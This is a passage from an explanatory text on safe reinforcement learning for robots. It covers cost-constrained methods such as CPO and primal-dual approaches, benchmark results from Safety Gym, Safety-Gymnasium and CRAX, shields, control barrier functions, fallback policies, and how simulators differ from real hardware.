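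Achiam and colleagues saw this happen with their four-legged robot. It kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. When they started λ at 1,000 for a simpler robot, that robot met its limit but sometimes earned much less reward. A high starting λ also protects only temporarily, because λ falls while the robot is behaving well and may be too low when the robot discovers something new.

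One refinement sets λ with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the present excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is changing. This lets λ adjust before a large excess has built up.

### A limit on every update

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the policy close to its cost limit throughout training. CPO recalculates λ at each update instead of carrying it over from the last one. It uses episodes from the current policy to predict how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It searches only among policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much their action choices differ, is at most a set amount δ. From these, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. If none qualifies, that update only reduces cost,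 without regard to reward.

The prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error:

$$C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here C is the discounted total cost and γ is the discount factor. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over again.

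The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so if ε is 0.1, the new policy's cost could be up to 140 above the limit. But if each step's cost is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible outcome. Smaller updates tighten the bound slowly, because dividing the possible excess by 10 requires a δ that is 100 times smaller. The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, but the practical version uses approximations and a limited sample of episodes.

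In the 2017 experiments, CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit on the two simplest tasks, while the primal-dual method often overshot or undershot it.

### What an average hides

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still be very dangerous. Suppose 1 per cent of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero. The average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet 10,000 episodes would include about 100 disasters. The limit would allow about 250. The constraint in a CMDP also does not distinguish this policy from one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

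Ray and colleagues describe two limits on tail risk, the risk from rare but very bad outcomes. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a set level. If the level is 100 and the permitted probability is 0.1 per cent, the policy in the example fails. The other constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. In the example, that average is 200, far above 25.

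Tail limits need more data than limits on expected harm because they depend on rare events. A batch of 1,000 episodes contains only ten from the worst 1 per cent, and it will probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

A stricter approach sets a limit for each state or each step, so that a robot cannot make up for a dangerous moment by being careful later. One version limits the expected cost of the policy's next action in every state. Kushwaha and colleagues describe an even stricter version that allows no violation at any step. It suits a robot arm whose motors can be permanently damaged the first time they exceed their maximum torque, or a drone that must stay between two altitudes. This is hard to guarantee with a learning algorithm alone, so engineers often add a safety filter.

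### Testing constrained learners

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019) became a model for testing these methods. In its simulated tasks, a robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box through a cluttered arena, and the layout changes with every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's total, called its cost. The experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so a robot could do something unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps and still stay within the limit.

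They also recorded the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It counts every unsafe contact, including those within the limit, because each one is a harm. But it can hide a bad start in a long run, or give the same score to a steady learner and one that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour.

The results reversed those of 2017, although Achiam worked on both papers. Across 18 tasks, CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by 59 per cent of the amount that PPO's did. PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Two primal-dual methods exceeded the limit by only 2 to 3 per cent of PPO's amount. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's results to approximation errors, which they said mattered on these harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of unsafe states, which the 2017 version used as an extra margin of safety.

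The primal-dual methods earned only 24 and 33 per cent as much reward as PPO. With a four-legged robot called Doggo, they earned 0 and 5 per cent as much, so they met the limit largely by failing at the task.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended these tests. In its experiments, a primal-dual version of PPO swung more widely around the limit during training than CPO did. But in the table of results, CPO exceeded the limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks, and primal-dual PPO on only 6. The version with a PID controller spent less of its training far above the limit, but exceeded it on 11 of the 20 tasks in the same table. A method can therefore look better or worse depending on whether the tester examines all of training or only the results table.

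CRAX, released in June 2026, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium. They tested seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, and the results average ten runs. A method counts as safe on a combination if its final policy has an average cost below 25, and the safe method that earns the most reward wins.

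| Method | How it treats cost | Safe (of 24) | Wins (of 24) | Highest final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 | 1,244.7 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it with a fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts λ by the primal-dual method | 23 | 2 | 25.3 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts λ with a PID controller | 19 | 1 | 26.5 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much of its cost limit remains | 6 | 1 | 480.5 |
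| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 17 | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | Puts a price on cost and keeps updates small | 20 | 6 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 | 36.3 |

The last column shows that many of the failures were near misses. PPOPID failed on five combinations, but its cost never went above 26.5, while the fixed weight led to a cost almost 17 times the limit. Adjusting the weight during training clearly works better than guessing it.

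Methods that stayed within the safety limit often achieved very little. At the hardest level of one task, a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor. Five methods stayed within the limit, and the best of them, P3O, earned 0.1 points, compared with 15.6 for PPO. On the hardest version of a navigation task, PPOLag, the most reliably safe method, earned 7.0 points, while P3O earned 56.0 within the same limit.

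These rankings may change with the algorithms' settings. On the block-pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, well above the 50 that FOCOPS earned in the same set of tests. PPOSauté was even more sensitive to its own settings. On the navigation task, one change cut its average cost from 99.8 to 0.2, but its reward fell from 36.9 to −0.6.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training at the easiest level. On two of the eight tasks, none of the four exceeded it. On five of the other six, P3O, which had the most wins, had the worst violations. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its cost during training exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average, making its average cost over twice the limit. Its final policy had a cost of only 19.3, so a table of final scores would list it as safe. PPOPID had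 smaller violations than PPOLag wherever either had any. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout training on the humanoid task, but it barely learned to move.

These differences matter a great deal if the robot learns among people, but little if all the training happens in a simulator and only the final policy reaches the real world. Real robots also usually have to rely on cameras, and learning from images made the CRAX tasks much harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, including PPO with no limit. Ji and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work, and a policy that keeps to its limit in a simulator may exceed it when deployed in an environment with different dynamics.

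### Learning without visiting unsafe states

The methods in these benchmarks cause some harm during training and learn from it. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim instead for a learner that visits no unsafe states during training.

Lim and colleagues' method builds on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Because Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, they collect all the experience with a separate behaviour policy, π_b, that stays within a set of safe states. This policy can perform poorly at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find a better policy.

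A learner trained this way never sees anything go wrong, so its data contains no sign that untried actions are dangerous. It may give those actions values that are far too high. To prevent this, the method trains Q towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \beta \ln \sum_{a} \tilde{\pi}_b(a \mid s')\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s', a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The policy π̃_b is the behaviour policy mixed with a little random choice, so that every action has some probability. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, however unusual the action. Here, an action that the behaviour policy rarely takes has little influence unless its Q-value is very high. The number β controls how far the learner can move away from the behaviour policy.

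The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π̃_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β). Suppose π̃_b goes left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, and the Q-values are 1 for left and 2 for right. The final policy then goes right 23 per cent of the time if β = 1 and 86 per cent of the time if β = 0.25.

The method depends on already having a safe behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues tested it on two small simulated problems where they could provide one. In FrozenLake, a character crosses a grid of 16 squares, some of which are holes. The researchers gave moves into holes a probability of zero, supplying knowledge that a learner would otherwise have to gain by falling in. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and they counted any angle beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. They trained a neural network to imitate an existing controller that could balance the pole. A factory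 with a reliable controller could provide a behaviour policy this way, but a robot facing a new task often has no controller to imitate.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour policy may in practice have a small chance of reaching an unsafe state. The final policy isn't guaranteed to be safe either, since π̃_b gives every action some probability, including dangerous ones. In FrozenLake, the method learned a better policy than the one that collected its data. In CartPole, it reached the best possible score in the two-action version, and for most reward levels it had fewer unsafe episodes than the alternatives. It did poorly in the most restricted versions, where it became too cautious, probably because its estimate of the behaviour policy was inaccurate.

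## Filters and fallback policies that override unsafe actions

A cost limit shapes what a robot learns, but it does not block individual actions. If the cleaning robot's policy selects mopping a socket, the robot does it, and the cost only affects later updates. An override checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors and replaces any that fail. The Blocker that imitated human decisions in Atari games was an early override, but it missed catastrophes that looked unlike its training examples. If engineers instead compute the check from a model of how the environment behaves, the override can stop a kind of accident that has never happened before.

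There are three main kinds:

| Override | Input | Check | Output | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment | Could this action lead to an unavoidable violation? | A list of permitted actions, or a safe replacement | The environment does something the model rules out |
| Control barrier function | A measure of the safety margin and a model of how actions change it | Would this action use up the margin too quickly? | The nearest action that passes | The margin is wrong or leaves out a danger |
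| Fallback policy | A cautious policy and a test of when it must take over | Could the cautious policy still keep things safe after this action? | The cautious policy's action | The test comes too late, or the cautious policy is unsafe |

### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. A designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model with a finite number of states. The abstraction need not give probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

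The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

An algorithm turns the rule and the abstraction into a game in which the environment is an opponent that wins if the rule is broken. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks the rule as dangerous. It then works backwards, marking any state where, whatever the controller does, some response from the environment leads to a state already marked. It stops when it finds no more states to mark. The shield then permits an action only if every possible response leads to an unmarked state.

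In the tank, opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

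A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished learning.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must choose how to reward the action the learner originally proposed. That action can receive a penalty, but this does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Alternatively, it can receive the reward that the replacement earned, but then the unsafe action is rated as highly as the safe one, and the reward gives the learner no incentive to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

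They tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine should surface, without changing the score. The shields had very good information in these tests. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator's state, while the learner saw only the screen.

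### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute guarantee of safety is often impossible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone that shares the air with other aircraft. If the other aircraft can fly in any way at all, no action by the drone rules out a collision, so no shield exists. A probabilistic shield lowers the requirement. It permits an action if the chance of an accident within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming that the drone behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

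That assumption leaves a loophole. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent over four steps, and a shortcut between two buildings has an 8 per cent risk of a crash each time, while the long way round has no risk. The shield permits the shortcut because the drone could take the long way from then on. At the next step, it permits the shortcut again for the same reason. A drone that takes the shortcut four times has a 28 per cent chance of crashing, although the shield approved every step.

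*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole with a budget for the probability of a violation. The shield permits a choice only if the expected budget afterwards is no larger than the current budget, where a crash counts as a budget of 1. A drone that starts with 10 per cent and takes the shortcut can have at most 2.2 per cent left if it survives, since 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.022 is about 0.10. That is too little for the shield to permit a second shortcut.

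Their main concern is how the designer gets the 8 per cent figure. Most shields require the designer to know the probabilities that matter for safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say is seldom true in practice. A designer can estimate them from data, but a shield built on single best estimates can violate its own safety threshold, and in their experiments some did. Their method computes a set of possible probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and the shield uses the worst values in the set. If the estimated risk of the shortcut is between 5 and 12 per cent, the shield uses 12 and forbids the shortcut. As more data is collected, the set shrinks and the shield becomes less restrictive.

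The method still needs data about dangerous transitions before the shield exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest getting it from earlier runs or a simulator. But a guarantee based on simulator data would apply to the simulator, and would hold in the real world only if the real probabilities also lay within the set.

The size of the model is another obstacle. Designers can shrink it by dropping whatever does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. The 2025 review reports shields for environments with billions of states but adds that real applications may need far more. Computing a shield is also hard when the robot cannot see the whole state. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) handles this case by splitting the model into parts and computing shields for them in parallel. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement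 Learning* (2026) makes the programming easier with a Python library that adds shields to standard training code, though the user still has to supply the model of the environment.

### Control barrier functions

A robot that moves smoothly through a room does not have a convenient list of states. Control engineers use a different check for such machines. They choose a function h that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one, and require each step to satisfy

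$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\, h(\text{now})$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining safety margin in one step. If h starts at or above 0, it can then never become negative. A function for which some available action always meets this condition is called a control barrier function.

Suppose h is the cleaning robot's distance from a wall in metres, starting at 2, and α is 0.1. After the next step h must be at least 1.8, so the robot may move at most 0.2 m closer. From 1.8 m it may move at most 0.18 m closer. If it approaches as fast as the rule permits, it is still 0.7 m away after ten steps, and it never reaches the wall. A larger α would let the robot approach faster and brake later.

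The filter changes the policy's proposal as little as possible. If u is the proposed movement and a is the direction in which h increases fastest, the condition becomes a · u ≥ −αh, at least approximately. When a proposal fails it, the filter uses

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u + \frac{(-\alpha h - a \cdot u)}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

If the policy proposes moving 0.5 m towards the wall and 0.3 m along it, the filter adds 0.3 m of movement away from the wall, so the robot moves only 0.2 m closer but still goes 0.3 m along it. A computer can evaluate this formula almost instantly, which matters when thousands of simulated robots are training at once.

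It is difficult to guarantee that a suitable action always exists. Distance to the wall works as h if the robot can stop within a single step. But a heavy robot that needs 0.5 m to brake may be 0.4 m from the wall, with h still above 0, and have no action that avoids a collision. The designer therefore has to make h depend on speed as well as distance, and finding such a function is hard for a humanoid robot with dozens of joints.

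A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026), a filter may cause a robot to circle forever, drift away without limit, or come to rest in the wrong place. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar can drive up to the pillar and stop, because the filter keeps cancelling the policy's forward commands. Chen and colleagues adjust the controller and the filter together to remove such resting points. Their method covers systems with linear dynamics, and they tested it in numerical simulations.

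Some dangers are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) considers a robot arm that must lift an open bag without spilling it, using only camera images. Filters for such tasks learn what counts as failure from labelled examples, and learn to predict failure from the experience of a cautious policy. The task policy behaves differently from the cautious one, so it takes the robot into situations where those predictions are poor. In one test, a simple filter of this type prevented spilling but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag.

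### Removing the filter after training

A filter that stays on after training has to run at every control step and needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position. Both requirements are hard to meet on a humanoid robot with limited computing power and noisy sensors. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a control barrier function only during training in simulation, with the aim of making the policy safe enough to run without it.

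The method combines a filter with a reward penalty. The filter corrects each unsafe action the learner proposes, so the simulated robot makes only safe moves. The learner loses reward whenever its proposal breaks the barrier condition, and loses more the further the proposal was from the corrected action. This penalty gives the learner an incentive to propose safer actions, which the filter alone does not.

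Yang and colleagues measured the effect in a simple simulated task, in which a robot crosses a flat area with obstacles. They trained policies with the filter, the extra reward term, both or neither, then ran each policy in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the percentage of successful runs:

| Training | Filter on afterwards | No filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0 | 92.7 |
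| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9 |
| Neither | – | 51.4 |

Removing the filter from the best policy raised its failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. Without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. Alshiekh and colleagues' argument about shields would lead us to expect this, since the learner had come to rely on the filter's corrections.

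Judging by the table, most of the safety that remains once the filter is removed also seems to come from the reward term, which reached 91.9 per cent success by itself. The filter mainly helped during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning. It mattered more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the training, typically about a fifth of the robot's top speed. Success without a filter was then 91.7 per cent for the combined method and 87.6 per cent for the reward term alone.

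They then ran policies on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, with no filter and no further training. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs, indoors and outdoors, by feel, with no camera view of the steps. On stairs 30 cm high, the robot caught its foot and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier function, but got up and down with the new policy. These demonstrations did not include a count of failures over many attempts, so they do not show whether the real robot had a drawback like the one in the simulated task. One barrier function measured the distance from the robot's body to an obstacle and the other measured the distance from its foot to the next step, so neither would stop the robot from simply falling over.

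*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes the opposite approach and calls it critical to keep the same filter in training and deployment. During training, the policy experiences the consequences of each correction and learns strategies that rarely need one. The filter uses a learned estimate of safety to search for a safe action close to the proposed one, and hands control to a learned fallback policy if the search fails. Both approaches aim for a policy that seldom triggers the filter. The CBF-RL results favour leaving the filter on wherever the robot can run it reliably, because doing so cut failures from 7 per cent to 1, a reduction that justifies a good deal of extra computing for a robot near people.

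### Learning to undo

A fallback policy takes full control for a while instead of correcting single actions. The main problem is deciding when it should take over, because if it does so too late, it may be unable to prevent an accident.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), an early example with deep neural networks, defined safety as being able to get back to the start. It trained a forward policy to attempt the task together with a reset policy to return the robot to its starting position. The reset policy also learns a value Q(s, a) for each action. In the simplest case, this is the probability that the reset will succeed if the robot takes action a in state s. If the value for a proposed action is below a threshold, the robot does not take the action and the reset policy takes over.

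In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a person would have had to reset the environment by 78 per cent, without slowing learning. On a simulated task in which an arm pushes a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. On another, in which a two-legged robot runs along a cliff, it earned more reward than ordinary training with about a tenth as many resets.

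The reset policy starts untrained, however, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. They tried to reduce the problem by training up to 50 networks to estimate Q and treating differences between their estimates as a warning. With a single network, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. The method also treats all irreversible mistakes alike, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were in simulation.

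### Exploring within a budget

Later methods start with a fallback policy that is already safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe SOOPER, which works within the cost limit of a CMDP. Its fallback policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data and may be slow and timid, as long as it keeps to the limit. At each step t the learner proposes an action, and SOOPER carries it out only if

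$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far in this episode and d is the cost limit. The term Q̂ is a pessimistic forecast of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback policy acts instead.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cleaning robot has already incurred a cost of 8, and discounting is negligible. The robot proposes to squeeze past a table of vases. Its model predicts a further cost of 12, for a total of 20, which is within the limit. But the model has little data about that part of the room, so SOOPER adds 6 to the forecast for uncertainty. The new total of 26 exceeds the limit, so the fallback policy takes the robot the long way round. Once the robot has more data about the area, the added amount shrinks and SOOPER may permit the same move.

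SOOPER keeps most of the risky trial and error inside a learned model of the environment. The policy trains there without a cost limit, but each simulated run ends where the fallback policy would have taken over in reality. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from there. It therefore gains by staying within the real limit if it can outperform the fallback policy, and loses little by letting the run end if it cannot. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain leads the real robot to collect the data the model lacks. In an experiment without these early endings, the learner kept triggering the fallback policy and incurred high costs.

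Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. This is stronger than the usual guarantee for primal-dual methods, which covers only the final policy. They also proved that the average performance over training approaches that of the best policy within the limit. The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designer knows constants that bound how quickly they can change.
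- The dynamics are simple enough, in a precise mathematical sense, to learn from limited data, and any randomness follows a normal distribution.
- The true dynamics lie within the range that the model considers plausible.
- The fallback policy keeps to the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start.
- Someone or something resets the robot after each episode.

An office would break the smoothness assumption, because moving a mop by one centimetre can raise the safety cost from zero to that of a fire. The practical version of SOOPER also departs from the theory, because it uses a group of neural networks as its model and measures uncertainty by their disagreement. This disagreement is not guaranteed to cover the true dynamics, so the experiments have to show whether the method works where the proofs don't apply.

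The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER controlled it 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the motion-capture cameras that tracked it. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five full training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the fallback policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The result was similar when the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

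The car could hit a tyre without breaking the limit. Each collision was measured by the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle touch added little and a crash at full speed added a lot, and the limit applied to the expected total. This measure is sensible for a toy car among tyres but would need rethinking for a machine among people, where even one hard collision is too many. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without resets to future work.

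In simulated tests with altered dynamics, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit on all five tasks. The fallback policies in these tests came from SPiDR, a method for training cautious policies in varied simulators. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's actions, a kind of disturbance the theory does not cover. In another test, a hand-written fallback policy that only braked kept the robot safe, but learning was slower than with a trained fallback policy, which also gave the learner a useful starting point.

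### A teacher built from physics

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), by contrast, tries to keep the robot inside a fixed safe region at every moment. It divides the work between a "student" that learns, a "teacher" that uses equations of motion, and a trigger that switches between them. The trigger hands control to the teacher when the robot reaches the edge of a smaller region inside the safe one. For example, if a four-legged robot's body must stay within 10 cm of its normal height, the teacher might take over when it is 6 cm off. The buffer gives slow sensors, computers and motors time to respond.

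When the teacher takes over, it updates its equations from the latest sensor readings and calculates a controller that will bring the robot back to the inner region. The student learns from these rescues as well as from its own experience. The share of rescues in its training data grows as the robot gets closer to the limit, so the student gets plenty of practice with rare emergencies.

The teacher's guarantee holds only if the difference between its equations and the real robot stays below a known bound. Mao and colleagues accept that the difference may exceed this bound in conditions such as a snowstorm, so they add a mechanism that estimates it as the robot moves and tries to compensate when it grows too large.

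The researchers tested Real-DRL on a real four-legged robot indoors. It kept the robot within its limits, while a policy from an earlier method, trained in a simulator with varied friction and delays, did not. To see what the student had learned, the researchers switched off the teacher in episodes 1 and 20. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of practice, the student could keep the robot safe by itself. With the teacher available, the robot also coped with kicks, sideways pushes and a sudden load of about 4 pounds on its back. The student ran without its teacher only briefly, so the test gives little idea of how often the robot would fall in a day's work.

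On a simulated course with rough ground and unexpected ice, the robot fell or hit something with each of four rival methods. With the teacher alone, it finished safely in 55.5 seconds. The full system, which adds the student, finished in 45.3 seconds and used about a fifth less energy.

SOOPER and Real-DRL suit different machines. Real-DRL needs good equations of motion and clear physical limits, which engineers have for a walking robot. SOOPER doesn't need these equations, but it requires a fallback policy that is safe from the first episode, and it allows a certain amount of harm. A physics-based teacher could keep the cleaning robot upright, but equations of motion don't describe which objects in an office are fragile.

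### Wrong models and faulty sensors

The water-tank shield relies on the inflow never exceeding 2 litres per second. If a new pump delivers 3, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, which can add 9 litres and overflow the tank. When the tank does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts it as a win for the controller, and the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues considered some model unavoidable, since without one there is no way to tell which actions are unsafe.

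A sensor error can cause the same failure in a barrier function. Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor always reads 30 cm too far. The robot measures 2 m to the wall when the true distance is 1.7 m, and approaches as fast as the filter permits with α at 0.1. It hits the wall on the 19th step, even though every step passed the filter's check. If the size of the error is known, a designer can add a 30 cm margin, but that would not help with a glass door that the sensor does not detect.

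Designers can include some faults in the model. The 2025 review of shields recommends treating sensors and motors as parts that fail with a small probability, because assuming they never fail is too optimistic and assuming they always fail makes every action unsafe. This approach covers only the kinds of failure the designer has thought of, and it needs a reasonable estimate of how often each one happens.

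Learned measures of uncertainty are meant to catch unsafe actions that other checks miss. SOOPER acts cautiously when its neural networks make different predictions, but networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. A reinforcement learner can exploit such errors in an override, just as it can exploit errors in a simulator.

An override must also bring the machine to a safe state. The review suggests that a drone outside its safe region could brake or land, but landing on a busy road is dangerous. Engineers often have to test such responses in a simulator, because provoking real emergencies would be dangerous. If the simulator has the wrong friction or leaves out a delay, an override can pass those tests and still act too late on the real machine.

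## Where simulators depart from the real world

Wrong friction and missing delays enter a simulator at particular points in its calculation. A physics simulator divides time into short steps, often of about a millisecond, and repeats the same routine in each one:

1. It reads the state, which lists the position and velocity of every part of the robot and every object nearby.
2. It adds up the forces on them, such as gravity and the push of the motors.
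3. It finds which objects are touching and calculates the forces between them.
4. It integrates, which means using the total force on each object to work out its new velocity and position.
5. It produces the readings that the robot's sensors would give, for example by drawing the picture its camera would see.

The policy chooses an action from those readings, and the routine starts again. Every stage simplifies something, usually to save computing time.

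### What each stage leaves out

The positions and velocities that a simulator tracks don't fully describe a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, while real parts bend and vibrate under load, and real joints have some play. Simulators also rarely model the battery. A motor's maximum force depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load, so a real robot can lack force when it accelerates hardest.

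Integration is approximate because real motion is continuous. A simple method updates velocity v and position x with

$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad x' = x + v'\,\Delta t$$

where a is the acceleration and Δt is the length of the step. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls for 0.4 seconds drops 78.5 cm. With steps of 10 milliseconds the formula gives 80.4 cm, and with steps of 1 millisecond it gives 78.7 cm, at ten times the computing cost. Long steps can also miss a collision altogether. A table-tennis ball travelling at 9 metres per second moves 9 cm in 10 milliseconds, which is more than twice its width. If the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step, the ball can pass straight through a thin bat.

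Contact is the hardest stage to calculate. Two hard objects that collide exert large forces on each other over a tiny distance, and surfaces can switch abruptly between sticking and slipping. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three popular simulators that take different shortcuts:

- Drake treats objects as slightly soft. They sink into each other a little, and a force that grows with the depth pushes them apart, as a stiff spring would.
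- MuJoCo relaxes the rule that objects exert force only when they touch. This makes the calculation fast and guarantees a single answer, but objects can glide along with a gap between them, or slip past each other as if through a thick liquid.
- Bullet adjusts the contacts one at a time, in repeated passes, and may stop before the forces are consistent with each other.

Acosta and colleagues report that engineers often set contact stiffness to make the simulation run fast, with little attention to realism.

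### Observation, action and dynamics

Da and colleagues sort the resulting differences by the part of the decision process they affect: observation, action, dynamics or reward. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and overall system design, but the two lists mostly cover the same faults. Reward differs from the other categories because a simulated objective can leave out something people value even when the physics is perfect.

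A simulated policy often observes the exact state, while a real robot gets readings that are late, noisy and incomplete, for instance because its own arm hides the cup it is reaching for. Simulators commonly imitate sensor noise by adding random errors that average out to zero, but real errors may not. Laconte, Deschênes and colleagues (2018), in *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling*, tested three lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. When the beam struck a surface at a glancing angle, the reading could be off by as much as 20 cm in a predictable way. If a robot's readings also had a random error of 2 cm, averaging 100 of them would cut the random error to 0.2 cm but leave the 20 cm error unchanged. A policy trained only on errors centred on zero has had no reason to learn to discount such readings.

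Simulated actions differ from real ones because most simulated motors respond instantly and exactly. In *Robotic Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023) measured the delays in a robot made of an industrial arm on a sliding frame. The arm took an average of 71 milliseconds to act on a command, and the frame took 64.5. The vision system took another 40 milliseconds to give the policy the ball's position. Seeing the ball and moving the arm therefore took about 111 milliseconds, over a quarter of the 0.4 seconds an amateur's shot takes to cross the table. A policy trained without these delays would swing too late.

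The arm also came with safety software from its manufacturer that stopped the arm instantly whenever it detected an imminent problem. D'Ambrosio and colleagues could not inspect this software, and had to work around it because the robot was operating near its limits. Aljalbout and colleagues list such mechanisms as a separate source of the gap. An override that exists only on the real robot changes what the policy's actions do there, so adding one for safety can make a simulator less accurate.

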